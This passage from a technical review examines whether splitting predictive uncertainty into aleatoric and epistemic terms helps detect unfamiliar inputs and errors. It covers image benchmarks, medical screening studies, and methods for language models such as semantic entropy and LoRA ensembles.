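However, the score in their plots is the highest class probability in the averaged prediction, not the mutual information. As the posterior narrows, the average has to approach the prediction of the single layer, so the experiment shows only that averaging makes less difference with more data. Mutual information may still rank inputs just as well, since a score can shrink for every input without changing their order.

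A small example shows that the ranking can get worse too. Suppose a classifier uses one feature, z, and gives the first class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−wz)). The posterior for w is normal with mean 1. Familiar inputs have z around 2, and an unfamiliar input has z = 20.

| Standard deviation of w | Epistemic term at z = 2 | Epistemic term at z = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.054 | 0.096 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.00000003 |

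With a standard deviation of 0.5, w is negative in 2.3% of the plausible models. Most of these models confidently choose the other class at z = 20, so the unfamiliar input has the higher score. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 takes about 25 times as much data. Almost no plausible model then has a negative w, so practically all of them confidently choose the same class at z = 20. At z = 2 none of them is completely confident, and small differences in w still change the probabilities, so the unfamiliar input now has the lower score.

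So Li and colleagues' claim can hold for mutual information, but whether it does depends on the model class. In this example, one parameter determines the predictions everywhere, so familiar data also reduce uncertainty about the prediction at z = 20. In Young's two-region construction, by contrast, no number of labels from one region reduces the epistemic term in the other.

### How the prior determines uncertainty away from the data

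In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) examined this dependence using exact Bayesian inference where possible, so that a poor approximation couldn't explain the results. They start with a learner with only two hypotheses, which make different predictions for every input. Data from a small region are enough to identify the right one, and the learner then has no epistemic uncertainty, even outside that region.

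A Gaussian process with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel behaves in the opposite way. Its prior gives the function's values at two points a covariance of exp(−d²/2l²), where d is the distance between the points and l is a length scale. Values at nearby points are therefore similar, and values at distant points are almost unrelated. Suppose the learner measures the function n times at one point, and each measurement has noise with a variance of 1. The variance that remains at distance d is

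1 − exp(−d²/l²) / (1 + 1/n).

| Measurements | Variance at the measured point | One length scale away | Three length scales away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.816 | 0.9999 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.636 | 0.9999 |

Even unlimited measurements would leave the variance at 0.9999 three length scales away. D'Angelo and Henning point out that the reduction in variance resembles an estimate of the density of the training inputs. Uncertainty under this kernel is therefore roughly a constant minus that density, which is what detecting unfamiliar inputs requires. They warn that the density estimate is likely to get much worse as the number of dimensions grows.

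Infinitely wide neural networks are also Gaussian processes, but their kernels depend on the activation function, the operation that each unit applies to its input. The most common one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative values with 0. Its kernel's prior variance changes from input to input, and the covariance between two inputs doesn't appear to depend on their distance in any simple way. In a two-dimensional problem, the ReLU kernel's uncertainty followed the data less closely than the RBF kernel's. Networks with a cosine activation function behaved almost like the RBF kernel. D'Angelo and Henning found similar patterns in networks of ordinary width, using a slow sampling method to approximate the posterior closely.

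The prior over the weights also matters. In one experiment, the same network fitted the data well under two priors, but its uncertainty away from the data was very different between them.

They also trained infinitely wide ReLU networks to tell pairs of MNIST digits apart. The most uncertain digit in the test set had a much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain picture of clothing. Since these were the extreme cases, the result shows that the two groups overlap, not that clothing usually scores lower. (D'Angelo and Henning measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the networks' outputs, not by mutual information.)

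Low uncertainty on an unfamiliar input is sometimes justified. In another experiment, the data followed a repeating wave. A model whose prior allowed only periodic functions had about half the test error of one with the RBF prior, 0.014 against 0.029. Its uncertainty also stayed low far from the data, because its prior included the assumption that the wave continued. If that assumption is correct, the low uncertainty is justified, but a detector based on epistemic uncertainty would miss inputs from outside the training range. D'Angelo and Henning conclude that the knowledge that helps a model generalise can make it worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

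### Confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) show in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks almost always make confident predictions far from their training data.

A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function in each. An input moved steadily outwards eventually stays in one region. From there, the difference between two classes' logits usually grows in proportion to the distance. If it grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, the leading one of the two has a probability of 73% at a distance of 2, 99.3% at 10 and 99.995% at 20.

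*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends the analysis to ensembles and dropout. It proves that as one feature of an input grows without limit, the highest class probability, the variance, the total uncertainty and the mutual information converge to fixed values. The proof assumes that in the outermost region, every logit of each network depends on every feature. This assumption can fail along a decision boundary parallel to one of the axes.

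Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these scores can't reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. The theorem shows that a score can't keep rising with distance, but it can still level off at a high value. If two networks are certain of opposite classes, the epistemic term stays at 0.693 nats at any distance. In the example with one feature and a standard deviation of 0.5, it levels off at 0.109. Whether the final value is high enough to flag an input depends on how many networks end up predicting each class, and Ulmer and Cinà acknowledge that it seems to depend on disagreement. In their two-dimensional experiments, mutual information was lowest around the training data, as it should be. An ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ had fewer large areas of constant uncertainty.

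The theorem is also less relevant to images than to measurements with no fixed upper limit. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes, about the result of Hein and colleagues, that pixel values have a maximum, so nobody can move an image outwards forever. For images, they propose training the network to have low confidence away from the data.

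Another remedy is to add an extra class whose probability is highest far from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence in the original classes. It wouldn't necessarily raise the epistemic term, because the networks could all assign a distant input to the extra class and so still agree. In that case, a user has to check the probability of the extra class instead.

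### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty

The main alternative is to measure unfamiliarity from the inputs themselves. Mukhoti and colleagues do this with a single network in a method called Deep Deterministic Uncertainty:

1. Train a classifier whose features change when the input changes, but not too abruptly. The features are the numbers that the network computes just before its final layer.
2. Run the training images through the network once, and fit a normal distribution to the features of each class, with its own mean and covariance.
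3. For a new input, compute the density of its features under the weighted sum of these distributions. A low density means that the input is unfamiliar.
4. If the density is high, use the entropy of the network's label probabilities to measure ambiguity. If the density is low, don't trust those probabilities.

A network can give an unfamiliar input almost the same features as a familiar one, which Mukhoti and colleagues call feature collapse. They reduce the risk with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch differences between inputs.

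Suppose there is only one feature, z, and two equally common classes. Within each class, z is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the class means are −2 and 2.

| Input | Feature density | Entropy of the label |
|---|---|---|
| ambiguous, z = 0 | 0.054 | 0.693 |
| clear, z = 2 | 0.199 | 0.003 |
| unfamiliar, z = 12 | 4 × 10⁻²³ | almost 0 |

The entropy identifies the ambiguous input but is lowest for the unfamiliar one. The density identifies the unfamiliar input. Unlike the aleatoric and epistemic terms, the entropy and density don't add up to a total uncertainty.

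Mukhoti and colleagues tested the method with three types of network on Dirty-MNIST, their set of clear and ambiguous digits, and used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar images. The entropy of the predictions separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones, but it was also high for many pictures of clothing. Its AUROC for detecting clothing was about 0.84 for all three networks. The feature density worked well only with suitable features. Its AUROC was 0.714 for LeNet, an early and simple design, 0.890 for the deeper VGG-16, and 0.999 for a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation.

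This comparison didn't include the mutual information of an ensemble, but an active-learning test on the same kind of data did. The pool had 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. Choosing images by feature density reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while choosing them by a single network's entropy never got much above 50%. Choosing by an ensemble's mutual information also did far better than the single network's entropy, and better than the ensemble's total uncertainty. This supports subtracting the aleatoric term when much of the data is ambiguous.

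On the standard image benchmarks, the feature density of one network often matched an ensemble and sometimes clearly beat it. The ensembles had five networks for CIFAR and three for ImageNet. All the CIFAR networks had residual connections.

| Familiar data, unfamiliar data | Feature density | Mutual information | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.979 | 0.972 | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.921 |
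| CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.911 | 0.909 | 0.901 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.875 | 0.770 | 0.795 |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.831 | 0.828 | 0.830 |
| ImageNet, ImageNet-O (ResNet-50) | 0.713 | 0.624 | 0.603 |
| ImageNet, ImageNet-O (VGG-16) | 0.543 | 0.606 | 0.587 |

VGG-16, which has no residual connections, is the only network in the table for which the density did worse than the ensemble's mutual information.

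### When the features overlap

Li and colleagues object that feature-based methods have the same basic problem as label uncertainty. The features come from a classifier, and its training doesn't require it to represent differences that don't help separate its classes. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, and showed it dogs. The features that distinguish a cat from an airplane or a truck may fit a dog equally well, and the two animals' features overlapped almost completely. A score based on distance from the training features had an AUROC of 0.537.

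To estimate how much information the features contain, they trained a linear classifier on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar features, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones. Even with this advantage, the classifier's AUROC for ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95 on features from the largest network they tested. They treat the remaining error as something no method could remove, but a nonlinear classifier might remove some of it.

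Detection also depends on choosing the right features. Li and colleagues improved the AUROC of the distance score by more than 0.10 on average when they kept only the directions that best separated a given set of unfamiliar images. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse for pictures of textures, plants and animals. Mukhoti and colleagues' results show a similar trade-off. When they used the same covariance for every class, the AUROC for a CIFAR-10 network rose from 0.979 to 0.984 on house numbers but fell from 0.913 to 0.829 on CIFAR-100.

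Li and colleagues didn't test Deep Deterministic Uncertainty itself. Its constraints should make complete overlap less likely, but they don't ensure that a cat differs from a dog much more than cats differ from each other.

### A third kind of uncertainty

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, argue that the usual split leaves out a third kind of uncertainty, about whether the input belongs to the domain of the training data at all. They call it domain uncertainty and represent it by p(x|D), the density of the input given the training data. Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty both take the input as given. The joint distribution includes all three:

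p(x,y|D) = p(x|D) p(y|x,D).

In their main experiment, they trained ensembles of five small networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mix of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% house numbers from SVHN. Total uncertainty tended to be higher for the house numbers than for the CIFAR-10 images, but the epistemic term wasn't systematically higher.

Aldomà and colleagues then discarded the most uncertain images and measured accuracy on the rest. Every house number that remained counted as an error, because no CIFAR-10 label is right for one. Accuracy was lowest when they measured uncertainty with the epistemic term. It was higher with the aleatoric term or the highest class probability, and highest by a wide margin when they multiplied that probability by the true input density.

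That last score can't be used in practice, because nobody knows the true density when a classifier is in use. The result shows only how valuable that information would be. The networks were also only about 68% accurate on CIFAR-10, so they must have been unsure about many familiar images.

Aldomà and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the upper limit on the epistemic term, which is log 5 for five networks. This limit could make very unfamiliar inputs look the same as moderately unfamiliar ones. But it doesn't explain why house numbers scored no higher than familiar images, because inputs affected by the limit would still have high scores.

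They also found that the epistemic term tended to rise with the aleatoric term, and took this as evidence that the split doesn't isolate ignorance. In another experiment, however, when they swapped up to half of the cat and dog labels in the training set, the average aleatoric term rose while the average epistemic term stayed almost the same, as the usual interpretation of the split predicts.

Aldomà and colleagues acknowledge that one can't tell from a low value of the joint distribution whether the input is unfamiliar, the label is noisy or the models lack data. In practice the density may dominate the product, because densities of images can differ by many powers of ten, while the probability of the top class among ten is always between 0.1 and 1.

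### When unfamiliar inputs look likely

Estimating p(x|D) for images is difficult. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2018 that generative models trained to do so sometimes give unfamiliar images a higher density than familiar ones. Li and colleagues found a similar failure in a more recent image generator, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. They scored each image by how poorly the model removed noise from it. The score flagged unfamiliar photographs of plants and animals fairly well but failed badly on unfamiliar textures, because the model often reconstructed them accurately.

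A better model of the familiar data doesn't necessarily make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. Li and colleagues fitted normal distributions to ImageNet features and then distorted the covariance. The fit to familiar images got worse, but detection of ImageNet-OOD images steadily improved.

An example with two normal distributions shows why even the correct density of familiar inputs may not be the best score for flagging unfamiliar ones. Familiar inputs have a mean of 0, unfamiliar inputs have a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The density of familiar inputs is the same at −2 and 2, although unfamiliar inputs are much more likely to be near 2. Ranking inputs by this density gives an AUROC of 0.855, while ranking them by their value gives 0.921. The best score depends on the ratio of the two densities, so it also requires the density of unfamiliar inputs.

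But the better ranking requires knowing where the unfamiliar inputs will be. If their mean were −2 instead, ranking by value would have an AUROC of 0.079, while ranking by density would still have 0.855. The density is the safer choice in this example for someone who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs supplies some of the missing information, but only about inputs like the examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and to put everything else in a third class, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples. The network put bottles and cans in the third class, but it didn't reliably put hamsters and mice there, which look more like porcupines.

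Even a perfect density might not match what a user means by "unfamiliar". Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with equal numbers of dogs and cats, but 1,000 breeds of dog and only 10 breeds of cat. Each breed of dog is then 100 times rarer than each breed of cat, so a density model that captures the breeds would assign a much lower density to an ordinary dog than to an ordinary cat. A user who wants to detect other species needs a model that ignores breed, but the training images alone don't determine which differences to ignore.

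## Does the epistemic term identify wrong predictions better than total uncertainty does?

The epistemic term usually doesn't identify wrong predictions better than total uncertainty does. A prediction can be wrong because the label is noisy or because the model hasn't learned enough, and the epistemic term leaves out the noise, while total uncertainty covers both causes. In a large benchmark on ImageNet, epistemic scores were among the worst at finding a deep ensemble's errors. But the epistemic term has been better than total uncertainty at finding missed cases of eye disease, which are a serious kind of error.

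### Why errors follow total uncertainty

If the posterior is accurate and the classifier chooses the label with the highest averaged probability, its chance of being wrong is 1 minus that probability, however much the individual models differ. With two classes, total uncertainty ranks inputs in the same order as this chance of error, because both rise as the averaged probability approaches 50%.

| Input | First model | Second model | Total | Epistemic term | Expected error rate |
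|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ambiguous | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0 | 50% |
| disputed | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.431 | 0.098 | 15.5% |
| apparently clear | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0 | 1% |

The epistemic term is highest for the disputed input, although the classifier is more than three times as likely to be wrong about the ambiguous one. If both models are wrong about the third input, neither score flags the error.

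With more than two classes, total uncertainty can also rank inputs in the wrong order for expected error rate. An averaged prediction split evenly between two classes has an entropy of 0.693 nats and an expected error rate of 50%. One that gives 60% to one class and 10% to each of four others has a higher entropy, 1.228 nats, but a lower expected error rate, 40%. The highest averaged probability is therefore a better guide to errors than entropy, which agrees with the selective prediction results of Hofman and colleagues.

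This argument holds only if the posterior is accurate. If the networks are too confident on inputs they disagree about, their disagreement could help identify errors that are not apparent from the averaged prediction. Experiments are needed to find out how often that happens.

### The ImageNet benchmark

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, ran the first large test of whether the two terms measure different things in practice. They reimplemented 19 methods of measuring uncertainty and tested 18 of them on ImageNet. Twelve of these have both an aleatoric and an epistemic term because they produce several predictions for each image, as dropout and ensembles do. Every method fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 for 50 passes through the data.

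Three of the tasks were:

- **Errors:** rank wrong predictions above correct ones.
- **Unfamiliar inputs:** rank corrupted photographs above clean ones. The corruptions, such as noise and blur, were at the second of five levels of severity, which was enough to reduce accuracy by 27%.
- **Human disagreement:** rank photographs by how much people disagreed about their labels.

On the first task, most methods came within 0.014 AUROC of a single ordinary network. Two methods that train a network to output a Dirichlet distribution did considerably better, but they classified images less accurately. They lost their advantage when Mucsányi and colleagues required the methods to have similar accuracy.

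Epistemic scores were among the worst at finding the deep ensemble's errors, but for a method called HET-XL they did as well as total uncertainty. HET-XL learns how much random noise to add to each image's internal features and makes a prediction for each random draw. Its predictions differ because of this learned noise, not because several models fit the data, so its success is little evidence of how well disagreement between plausible models identifies errors.

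Corrupting the images made errors more common but didn't always make them harder to detect. On ImageNet, accuracy fell below 25% at the highest severity, while the AUROC for detecting errors stayed almost constant. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell along with accuracy.

On the second task, the aleatoric term almost always detected corrupted photographs better than the epistemic term did. With dropout, the two were about equal for mild corruption, but the epistemic term fell behind as the severity increased. This conflicts with the CIFAR experiments of Schweighofer and colleagues and of Kotelevskii and Panov, in which epistemic scores often did best on degraded images. The epistemic term's advantage in those experiments therefore doesn't reliably extend to large pretrained networks.

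The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's features are from those of each class, detected corrupted photographs best. It was also the only method trained on such corruptions, at the same severity as in the test. Its advantage disappeared at the next severity level. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, the feature-density method that had done well on images from other datasets, came last with an AUROC of 0.675.

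Almost every method's best score had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 with human disagreement, measured as the entropy of people's labels. The epistemic term did notably well here too, although it is supposed to ignore ambiguity.

The similarity between the two terms helps explain these results. Their rank correlation across images was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10. Two scores that rank images in nearly the same order can't perform very differently on any task. Mucsányi and colleagues concluded that the decomposition fails to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

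### How the two terms become correlated

Part of the correlation comes from the data. Ambiguous photographs are relatively rare in ImageNet, so networks have less experience with them, and both kinds of uncertainty should be high for these images. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this unavoidable part by comparing people's disagreement about each image with the models' epistemic uncertainty, and found a rank correlation of at most 0.45. The true figure may be higher, because many images have the same level of human disagreement and a limited number of votes measures ambiguity only roughly.

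Another part comes from the calculation, because both terms are computed from the same logits. In the following example, two networks each output logits for two classes. The gap between the two logits always differs by 2 between the networks, and only the average gap changes.

| Logit gaps | Predictions for the first class | Aleatoric term | Epistemic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 27% and 73% | 0.582 | 0.111 |
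| 1 and 3 | 73% and 95% | 0.387 | 0.050 |
| 3 and 5 | 95% and 99% | 0.116 | 0.009 |

The networks' logits differ by the same amount in every row. But converting logits to probabilities shrinks these differences when the probabilities are near 0 or 1, so the epistemic term falls along with the aleatoric term. Any set of images that ranges from easy to hard will tend to produce this pattern.

Errors in the predictions also affect both terms. Suppose an accurate posterior would contain one model that predicts (0.6, 0.4) and another that predicts (0.4, 0.6). The aleatoric term would be 0.673 and the epistemic term 0.020. If training makes the networks overconfident, so that they predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the terms become 0.325 and 0.368. The total is still 0.693, but half of it has moved from the aleatoric term to the epistemic term. This kind of error makes both terms wrong in opposite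 directions, so it doesn't explain their positive correlation.

Small ensembles also link the aleatoric and epistemic terms, because they cannot produce some pairs of values. However, Christensen and colleagues found no clear trend in which term detected unfamiliar classes better as they added networks, so ensemble size is probably not the main reason one term does better than the other.

Mucsányi and colleagues also found a much weaker rank correlation, 0.15, between the Mahalanobis score and the entropy of a single network. They suggest this is because the two scores come from different parts of the network, and they recommend combining separate measures instead of splitting one set of predictions.

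### Changing one source of uncertainty at a time

The aleatoric and epistemic terms can be highly correlated even when the split works. If the most ambiguous images in a dataset are also the least familiar, perfect measures of ambiguity and unfamiliarity would be correlated too, as de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) prove in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They propose testing instead whether each term responds to its own source of uncertainty and not to the other. Both requirements are necessary, because total uncertainty responds to both sources without separating them.

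Their test has two experiments:

1. Train on between 1% and 100% of the data. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the training set grows, while aleatoric uncertainty should stay the same.
2. Randomly swap the labels of between 0% and 100% of the training examples. Aleatoric uncertainty should rise with the share of swapped labels, while epistemic uncertainty should stay roughly the same.

Each experiment measured the correlation between a term's average value and the classifier's error rate. The table shows the absolute value of each correlation for three deep ensembles.

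| Ensemble | Epistemic term, data size varies | Epistemic term, label noise varies | Aleatoric term, label noise varies | Aleatoric term, data size varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ideal result | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ImageNet, trained from scratch | 0.974 | 0.015 | 0.999 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | 0.958 | 0.312 | 0.927 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 0.734 | 0.985 | 0.975 | 0.904 |

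On ImageNet, the epistemic term came very close to the ideal result, but the aleatoric term did not, because it also changed with the amount of data. In the main experiments on photographs, clothing, wines and brain signals, the aleatoric term usually rose as the training set grew, whereas Wimmer and colleagues had mostly seen it fall. De Jong's team trained for more passes when there was less data, which may have made the networks too confident on small training sets.

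A change in the aleatoric term isn't necessarily caused by a flaw in the networks, because the term rose in the coin-flip example even with exact Bayesian updating. Correlation also doesn't measure the size of a change, so a tiny but steady drift can produce a correlation of 0.947.

The three networks in the pretrained ensemble started from the same ImageNet weights before training on CIFAR-10. Their epistemic term was very small and closely followed the label noise, which should not have affected it. Shared starting weights remove much of the variation between networks, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found with language models, so the shared start may partly explain this result, rather than pretraining itself.

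Toure and Stephens found a similar difference with a measure that does account for the size of the change. They replaced 10% to 50% of the training labels at random and compared the percentage changes in the two terms. For a Bayesian network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the epistemic term changed by at most 0.4% for each 10% rise in the aleatoric term. When they froze a pretrained network and trained only a Bayesian final part, it changed by 7% to 18%.

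They suggest that the high correlations in the ImageNet benchmark are therefore due to the pretrained networks as well as the formula. But this can't be the whole explanation because, according to de Jong and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 networks in the same benchmark were trained from scratch, and their terms were mostly even more correlated.

The two findings are compatible because adding label noise can leave a dataset's average epistemic term unchanged while the two terms still rank its individual images in almost the same order. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that success on averages doesn't guarantee success on individual inputs. Someone who wants to catch errors needs success on individual inputs, because they must decide whether to trust or reject each prediction separately.

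### Medical scans and street scenes

Separating the terms is also harder on real data than on simulated data. *ValUES* (Kahl, Lüth et al., 2024) shows this for segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of an image. The study tested whether aleatoric scores matched disagreement between annotators and whether epistemic scores detected unfamiliar images.

The simulated data were three-dimensional images of spheres and cubes. The spheres had blurred edges, and three simulated annotators drew the borders differently. Unfamiliar images were created by changing colours, shapes and positions. Aleatoric scores should match the annotators' disagreement, and they did so much better than epistemic scores.

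The real data included lung scans in which four people had outlined each nodule. The epistemic scores often matched the annotators' disagreement too, so the separation was no longer clear. The other dataset combined street scenes from a video game with photographs of real streets, which served as the unfamiliar images. To add ambiguity, Kahl and colleagues randomly changed the labels of whole categories, such as cars and pavements. Aleatoric scores generally captured this ambiguity better than epistemic scores, but how well they captured it varied greatly between methods.

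Epistemic scores detected unfamiliar images better than aleatoric or total scores on all the datasets. Their advantage was larger when the familiar images were more ambiguous. This supports the explanation that ordinary benchmarks make subtracting the aleatoric term look less useful than it is, because they contain few ambiguous images.

The best score for detecting failures, meaning images that the network segmented badly, depended on what caused them. Total uncertainty was consistently better than average on familiar data. Epistemic scores did best on the lung scans, and aleatoric scores did best on the street scenes, where the changed labels covered large areas and made failures more likely. Total uncertainty is therefore the safer choice for a user who doesn't know what causes most of a model's errors.

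These results average over several methods, and the "epistemic" score isn't mutual information in all of them. For one method, which learns to produce several plausible outlines, Kahl and colleagues treat mutual information as the aleatoric score. The results also depend on how the pixel scores are combined into an image score. On the lung scans, summing the pixel scores mostly measured the size of the nodule.

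Baur, Samek and Ma (2025), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty and its Disentanglement in multi-label Chest X-Ray Classification*, adapted the ImageNet benchmark to X-rays labelled for 14 conditions. They tested 13 methods with two types of network, both pretrained on ImageNet. The two terms were again significantly correlated for almost all the methods. The aleatoric term often detected blurred, noisy or partly covered X-rays as well as the epistemic term did, or better. The main exception was ensembles, whose epistemic term was the better detector with both types of network. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) also found that ensembles separated the two kinds of uncertainty best, in a smaller comparison that included photographs of facial expressions.

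Errors were harder to detect in the X-rays. Baur and colleagues used whichever of the three scores worked best for each method, and most methods still had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.75. None of the scores is therefore very reliable on this task, and the results don't show which one detects errors best.

### Missed disease in retinal photographs

In screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause permanent blindness, a missed case is much worse than a false alarm, which leads only to another examination. Toure and Stephens tested whether uncertainty scores could identify which photographs a doctor should check.

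The study used 39,970 photographs in four grades of severity, the highest two of which require treatment. The classifier was a Bayesian network that made 30 predictions for each photograph and was about 80% accurate. An uncertainty score ranks the photographs, a doctor takes the most uncertain ones, and the classifier decides the rest. Among the photographs left to the classifier, the miss rate is the share of serious cases that it labels as not needing treatment.

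Their main score uses the approximation that splits mutual information into one part for each class:

C_k = Var(p_k) / (2μ_k),

where p_k is one prediction's probability for grade k and μ_k is the average over the 30 predictions. The score for a photograph is the larger of the C_k values for the two serious grades. It therefore ignores doubt about whether a healthy eye has mild disease, except where that doubt also affects the serious grades.

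Dividing by the mean keeps disagreement about a rare grade from disappearing among larger variances elsewhere.

| Score used to choose photographs for the doctor | Miss rate, averaged over all levels of referral | Miss rate when the doctor takes 20% |
|---|---|---|
| total uncertainty | 0.604 | 0.401 |
| mutual information | 0.436 | 0.339 |
| summed variance of the serious grades | 0.650 | 0.409 |
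| largest C_k of the serious grades | 0.285 | 0.302 |

Mutual information did better than total uncertainty here, even though it didn't take into account which grades were serious. With total uncertainty, the average miss rate is much higher than the rate when the doctor receives 20% of the photographs, so the rate must have risen at some higher levels of referral. This is probably because the doctor receives the photographs that look ambiguous, while the classifier keeps the serious cases that it confidently labels healthy. Mutual information, which measures disagreement between predictions, seems to have revealed more of those cases.

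The comparison also differs from ordinary error detection because it uses the miss rate, which counts only one kind of error. The miss rate rises if the doctor takes serious cases that the classifier would have recognised. The theoretical argument for total uncertainty concerns the rate of all errors, so this result doesn't contradict it.

The separate class values can also show what kind of mistake the network made. The average mutual information was almost the same when the classifier called the most severe grade healthy (0.024 nats) as when it called that grade one level too mild (0.027 nats). But in the first case most of the disagreement concerned the second most severe grade, while in the second case more of it concerned the healthy grade.

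The advantage of C_k depended on how Toure and Stephens obtained the predictions. With dropout, its average miss rate was 0.419, hardly better than the 0.425 for mutual information. The lowest average miss rate, 0.197, came from a more complicated score that is high when the predictions shift probability back and forth between a serious grade and a milder one. That score also did best with an ensemble of five networks, at 0.223, but with the original Bayesian network it was only slightly better than mutual information. A hospital would therefore have to test the scores on its own model before choosing one.

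The approximation behind C_k is also least reliable for photographs in the most severe grade, where reliability matters most. By the paper's own check, it was reliable for only 63% of those photographs, compared with more than 94% of those in the two milder grades.

The comparison also omits the most obvious alternative, the averaged probability of serious disease for photographs that the classifier calls healthy or mild. This would be a fairer comparison because, like the C_k score and unlike total uncertainty and mutual information, it accounts for which grades are serious. If the posterior is accurate, this probability is the chance that the classifier is missing a serious case, and calculating it doesn't require splitting the uncertainty.

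## Can the decomposition be applied to language models?

Researchers can compute the decomposition for a language model, but the result depends on how they create the models whose disagreement the epistemic term measures. The scores work fairly well on questions with one right answer, but in the main test on questions with several valid answers, they did little better than chance.

One obstacle is that a large language model usually comes as a single trained network, not as several networks sampled from a posterior. With only one model, the epistemic term is always 0, and training several from scratch is very expensive. The other obstacle is that the output is text, and different strings can have the same meaning. A classifier's labels are mutually exclusive, but "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, so entropy computed over strings counts differences in wording as uncertainty.

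### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, deal with the wording in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question from the model. Fewer than 20 are often enough.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if a smaller language model judges that each implies the other, given the question.
3. Add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy of the totals.

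Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with probability 50%, "It's Paris" with 40% and "London" with 10%. The entropy is 0.94 nats over the strings but 0.33 nats over the meanings, because the first two answers mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues checked by hand how answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, had been grouped by meaning, and found the grouping was right 92.7% of the time.

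Semantic entropy can be read as total uncertainty or as the aleatoric term, but not as the epistemic term. Kuhn and colleagues describe predictive entropy as total uncertainty, and they avoid mutual information because it is hard to estimate for very large models. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) instead derives semantic entropy as the aleatoric term of a single model. Both descriptions fit, because total uncertainty and the aleatoric term are equal when there is only one model. But "aleatoric" is misleading here, because the entropy reflects missing knowledge as well as ambiguity. For example, a model that hasn't learned where an actor was born can lower its training loss by spreading its probability over several towns, which raises its entropy.

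### Ensembles of adapters

In *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) point out that many users can't keep even five large language models in memory. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to build an ensemble from one model. Each member m replaces a pretrained weight matrix W with W + B_m A_m, where B_m and A_m are thin matrices. If W is 4,096 × 4,096 and the adapter B_m A_m has rank 8, each member needs 65,536 new parameters for that matrix instead of 16.8 million.

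In *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, Balabanov and Linander (2024) compute the decomposition for Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, after fine-tuning it on multiple-choice questions. Each answer is a single token (the unit of text that the model predicts), so the same answer can't be worded in different ways. They calculate the epistemic term as usual, with the fine-tuned ensemble members as the plausible models. The prior is a normal distribution centred on the pretrained parameters, so training penalises LoRA adapters that change those parameters a lot.

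The mutual information then measures how much we would learn from the answer about which fine-tuned version is right, taking the pretrained model as given. All the fine-tuned versions share the mistakes from pretraining, so those mistakes may cause no disagreement. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that adapters produce much less spread than full fine-tuning, which is another reason to expect low mutual information.

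Some of the missing uncertainty may show up in the aleatoric term. Balabanov and Linander give the example of a prompt that asks for the square root of 123456789. The question has a definite answer, but they expect a high aleatoric term because this kind of model may be unable to calculate the answer, however much it is trained.

*Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) aims to reduce the computation further by using small draft models to estimate a large model's epistemic uncertainty.

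### Asking again with an earlier answer in the prompt

In 2024, Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed a method that needs only one model and no training. It checks whether one answer changes the model's forecast of the next.

The method samples an answer, states it in the prompt as a possible answer, and asks the question again. Let q(y₁) be the probability of the first answer and q(y₂|y₁) the probability of the second answer given a prompt that contains the first. The score is

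I(y₁;y₂) = Σ q(y₁) q(y₂|y₁) log [q(y₂|y₁) / q(y₂)],

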